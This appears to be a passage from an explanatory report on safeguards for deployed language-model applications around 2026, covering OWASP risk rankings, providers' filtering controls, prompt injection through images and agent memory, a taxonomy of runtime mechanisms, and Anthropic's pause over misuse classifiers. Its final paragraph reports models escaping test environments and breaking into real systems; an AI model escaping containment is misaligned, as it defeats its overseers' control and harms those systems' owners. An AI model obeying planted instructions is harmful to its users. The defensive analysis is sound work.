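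By 2026 attention had moved towards what agents do. The OWASP lists include "excessive agency", the risk of harm from a model that has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. It rose from eighth in the 2023 list to sixth in the second edition and third in 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP quoted Michael Bargury as saying that expert opinion and the incident records agree most clearly on excessive agency. Bargury's company, Zenity, sells security for agents, so this conclusion suits its business.

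Concern about leaks grew, though, and the disclosure of sensitive information rose from sixth place in 2023 to second in 2026. The category includes leaks by a company's own product, such as an assistant that reveals another customer's address, as well as leaks through staff. The ranking shows that buyers in 2026 had good reason to look beyond their staff's use of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how many did, because it ranks risks and doesn't record spending.

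### Safeguards that customers could not adjust or inspect

In early 2023, a company that rented a model had little control over the safeguards around it. This improved in the last three months of the year, when Microsoft introduced adjustable thresholds, OpenAI added a fingerprint to its responses, and AWS previewed custom topics.

By 2026 the large providers all offered something, but in different forms. Ansari compared their documentation as it stood in May.

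| Provider | What the customer could do about filtering |
|---|---|
| AWS | Pay for a filter and set its categories and thresholds |
| Google | Choose one of five blocking levels for each of four kinds of harm; other filters, such as the one for child abuse images, are fixed |
| OpenAI | Call a free moderation service from the application's own code, and add checks with OpenAI's toolkit |
| Anthropic | Receive a signal when the model refuses; Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers |

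A shop that used models from two of these companies would have to configure and test its filtering twice. Under any of the four arrangements, it could also put its own filter in front of both companies' models.

Inspecting the safeguards was still harder than adjusting them. The shop could use the providers' various logs of requests and administrative changes to reconstruct the events behind a complaint, but not to learn how often a provider's filter was wrong. Some providers offered tools for testing a model and reporting the results, but none signed the results cryptographically, so anyone relying on a report had to trust whoever produced it. OpenAI had scheduled its testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

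Customers also had no way to prove which model had produced an answer. One method runs the model inside a protected part of a chip, which can certify what software it is running. Google and Amazon sell such hardware, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered it for ordinary requests to their models, and attributed this to product decisions, not to missing technology. Another method, called a zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Researchers have demonstrated it for small models, but it would require far too much computation to be practical for the largest ones.

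So this explanation only partly applied by late 2026. Customers could choose or build their own filters, which most could not easily do in early 2023, but they still could not check much of what a provider said about its safeguards.

### Problems without a known solution

The NCSC warned that there was no certain defence against prompt injection, and that warning still applied in 2026. According to the new OWASP list, as quoted by Invicti, systems are exposed "everywhere a model reads untrusted input".

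There are more such places than there were in 2023. Invicti, which sells security testing, points to instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and to agents that store information between conversations. If the shop's assistant keeps notes about its customers and copies a planted instruction into one, the instruction can affect every later conversation in which the assistant reads that note.

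Checks on refunds were missing for reasons other than an unsolved problem. A competent programmer could have written the four-line refund policy in 2023, but no company had yet turned such checks into a product, and many buyers were not asking for one. There has also been some progress against prompt injection despite the unsolved problem, as CaMeL's guarantees show.

By 2026 the standard advice was to expect some attacks to succeed. Wilson, in OWASP's announcement of the new list, recommended "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what a system can access and do. Part of what seemed to be a lack of technology in 2023 was therefore a matter of where the controls were placed. The shop still cannot buy a filter that recognises every planted instruction, but it can block any payout over $100 that a manager has not approved, even if a planted instruction fools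 the model.

### Fifteen mechanisms in production

Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026 covers twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and rates fifteen as "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in commercial production. The rating does not measure how well a mechanism works, so a filter that misses half of all attacks would get the same rating as one that misses none.

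Of the other five mechanisms, two need more engineering, two need more research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

The rating requires little. Sandboxing, which confines an agent's code to an isolated environment, counts as deployable even though only OpenAI supplied a ready-made sandbox of its own. The other three providers mostly gave customers guidance on building one. Many of the fifteen also have little to do with the shop's problem, including counting tokens, limiting how many requests a customer can send, and choosing the country in which a model runs. The ones closest to runtime control are output filtering, permissions for agents' actions, sandboxing and the ability to switch a product off.

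Ansari rated all twenty mechanisms alone, and a second person then rated seven of them, chosen at random. The two agreed on five. They disagreed about cryptographic signatures on tool calls and access to a model's written reasoning, and both times the second rater chose the next, less ready category. If the second rater was right about both, the total would be thirteen. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 with small disagreements weighted less than large ones and 0.53 with all disagreements weighted equally. Neither figure is precise with only seven mechanisms, and nobody checked the other thirteen ratings.

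Ansari separately judged how well each mechanism would hold up against different adversaries. For users who try to misuse a product, these judgments depended heavily on the users' skill and resources.

| User trying to misuse the product | Mechanisms rated adequate, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Low capability | 13 |
| Medium capability | 6 |
| High capability, such as an intelligence service | 3 |

Ansari rated output filtering as adequate only against users of low capability. The ratings are one author's judgements, not the results of attacks. Where providers differed, Ansari generally assumed the strongest version on offer, so a company with a weaker version would do worse. The ratings agree with the experiments in which attackers adapted their prompt injections to the filter. They do not address coverage, and guardscope found routes around nearly every kind of action check.

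### Security companies buy the early suppliers

Several of the start-ups that sold early controls now belong to large security companies. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, and Palo Alto Networks announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI. In September 2025, F5 announced plans to buy CalypsoAI, CrowdStrike to buy Pangea, and Check Point to buy Lakera, whose filter was one of the nine products available in 2023.

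A shop may now be able to get a filter from its firewall supplier, with one contract and the logs in one place. It also has less reason to fear that a small supplier will run out of money. Established companies' purchases of start-ups show that they expected customers to pay for these controls, but not how often the filters make errors, because a company may buy a start-up for its engineers or customers as much as for its filter.

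### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had found that these were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company had also restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

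The essay describes another delay, with different causes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Of the two, only the pause in releases is direct evidence about filters.

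It is fairly strong evidence, because Anthropic has published more than any other company about making such filters accurate, and holding back a finished model costs it sales. The announcement also benefited Anthropic. Amodei writes that the company's reputation for responsible practices attracts recruits and puts pressure on competitors, and he argues in the essay for new laws. But those benefits hardly explain why a company would describe its own filters as inadequate if they were good enough.

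A more capable model can give more dangerous help, so a filter that lets through the same share of harmful requests may become unacceptable. The pause therefore does not mean that Anthropic's filters had got worse. Model developers have to keep improving their filters to keep the risk from rising.

Most companies can tolerate far more failures than Anthropic can. Suppose the shop receives ten attacks a day and its filter misses one. If the refund policy holds, a fraudulent refund costs the shop at most $100, and the shop may be able to recover the money using the log. A filter that would be excellent for the shop could still be far too weak for Anthropic, because one answer that helped somebody build a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

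The best evidence from ordinary business use is the low error rates of Uber's filter in production. But Uber measured those rates itself, and it had engineers to build the filter and real traffic to help it revise the policy. A small company that turns on a ready-made filter will probably get worse results.

Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that existing safeguards "solve most of the problems" for today's systems, but calls Anthropic's standards for future systems "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz gives no measurements, and events in 2026 are evidence against applying the first remark broadly. Johnson reports that models from several leading developers escaped their test environments that summer and in some cases broke into real systems. Those models were far more capable of getting around their controls than an assistant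 that can only look up orders and request refunds.
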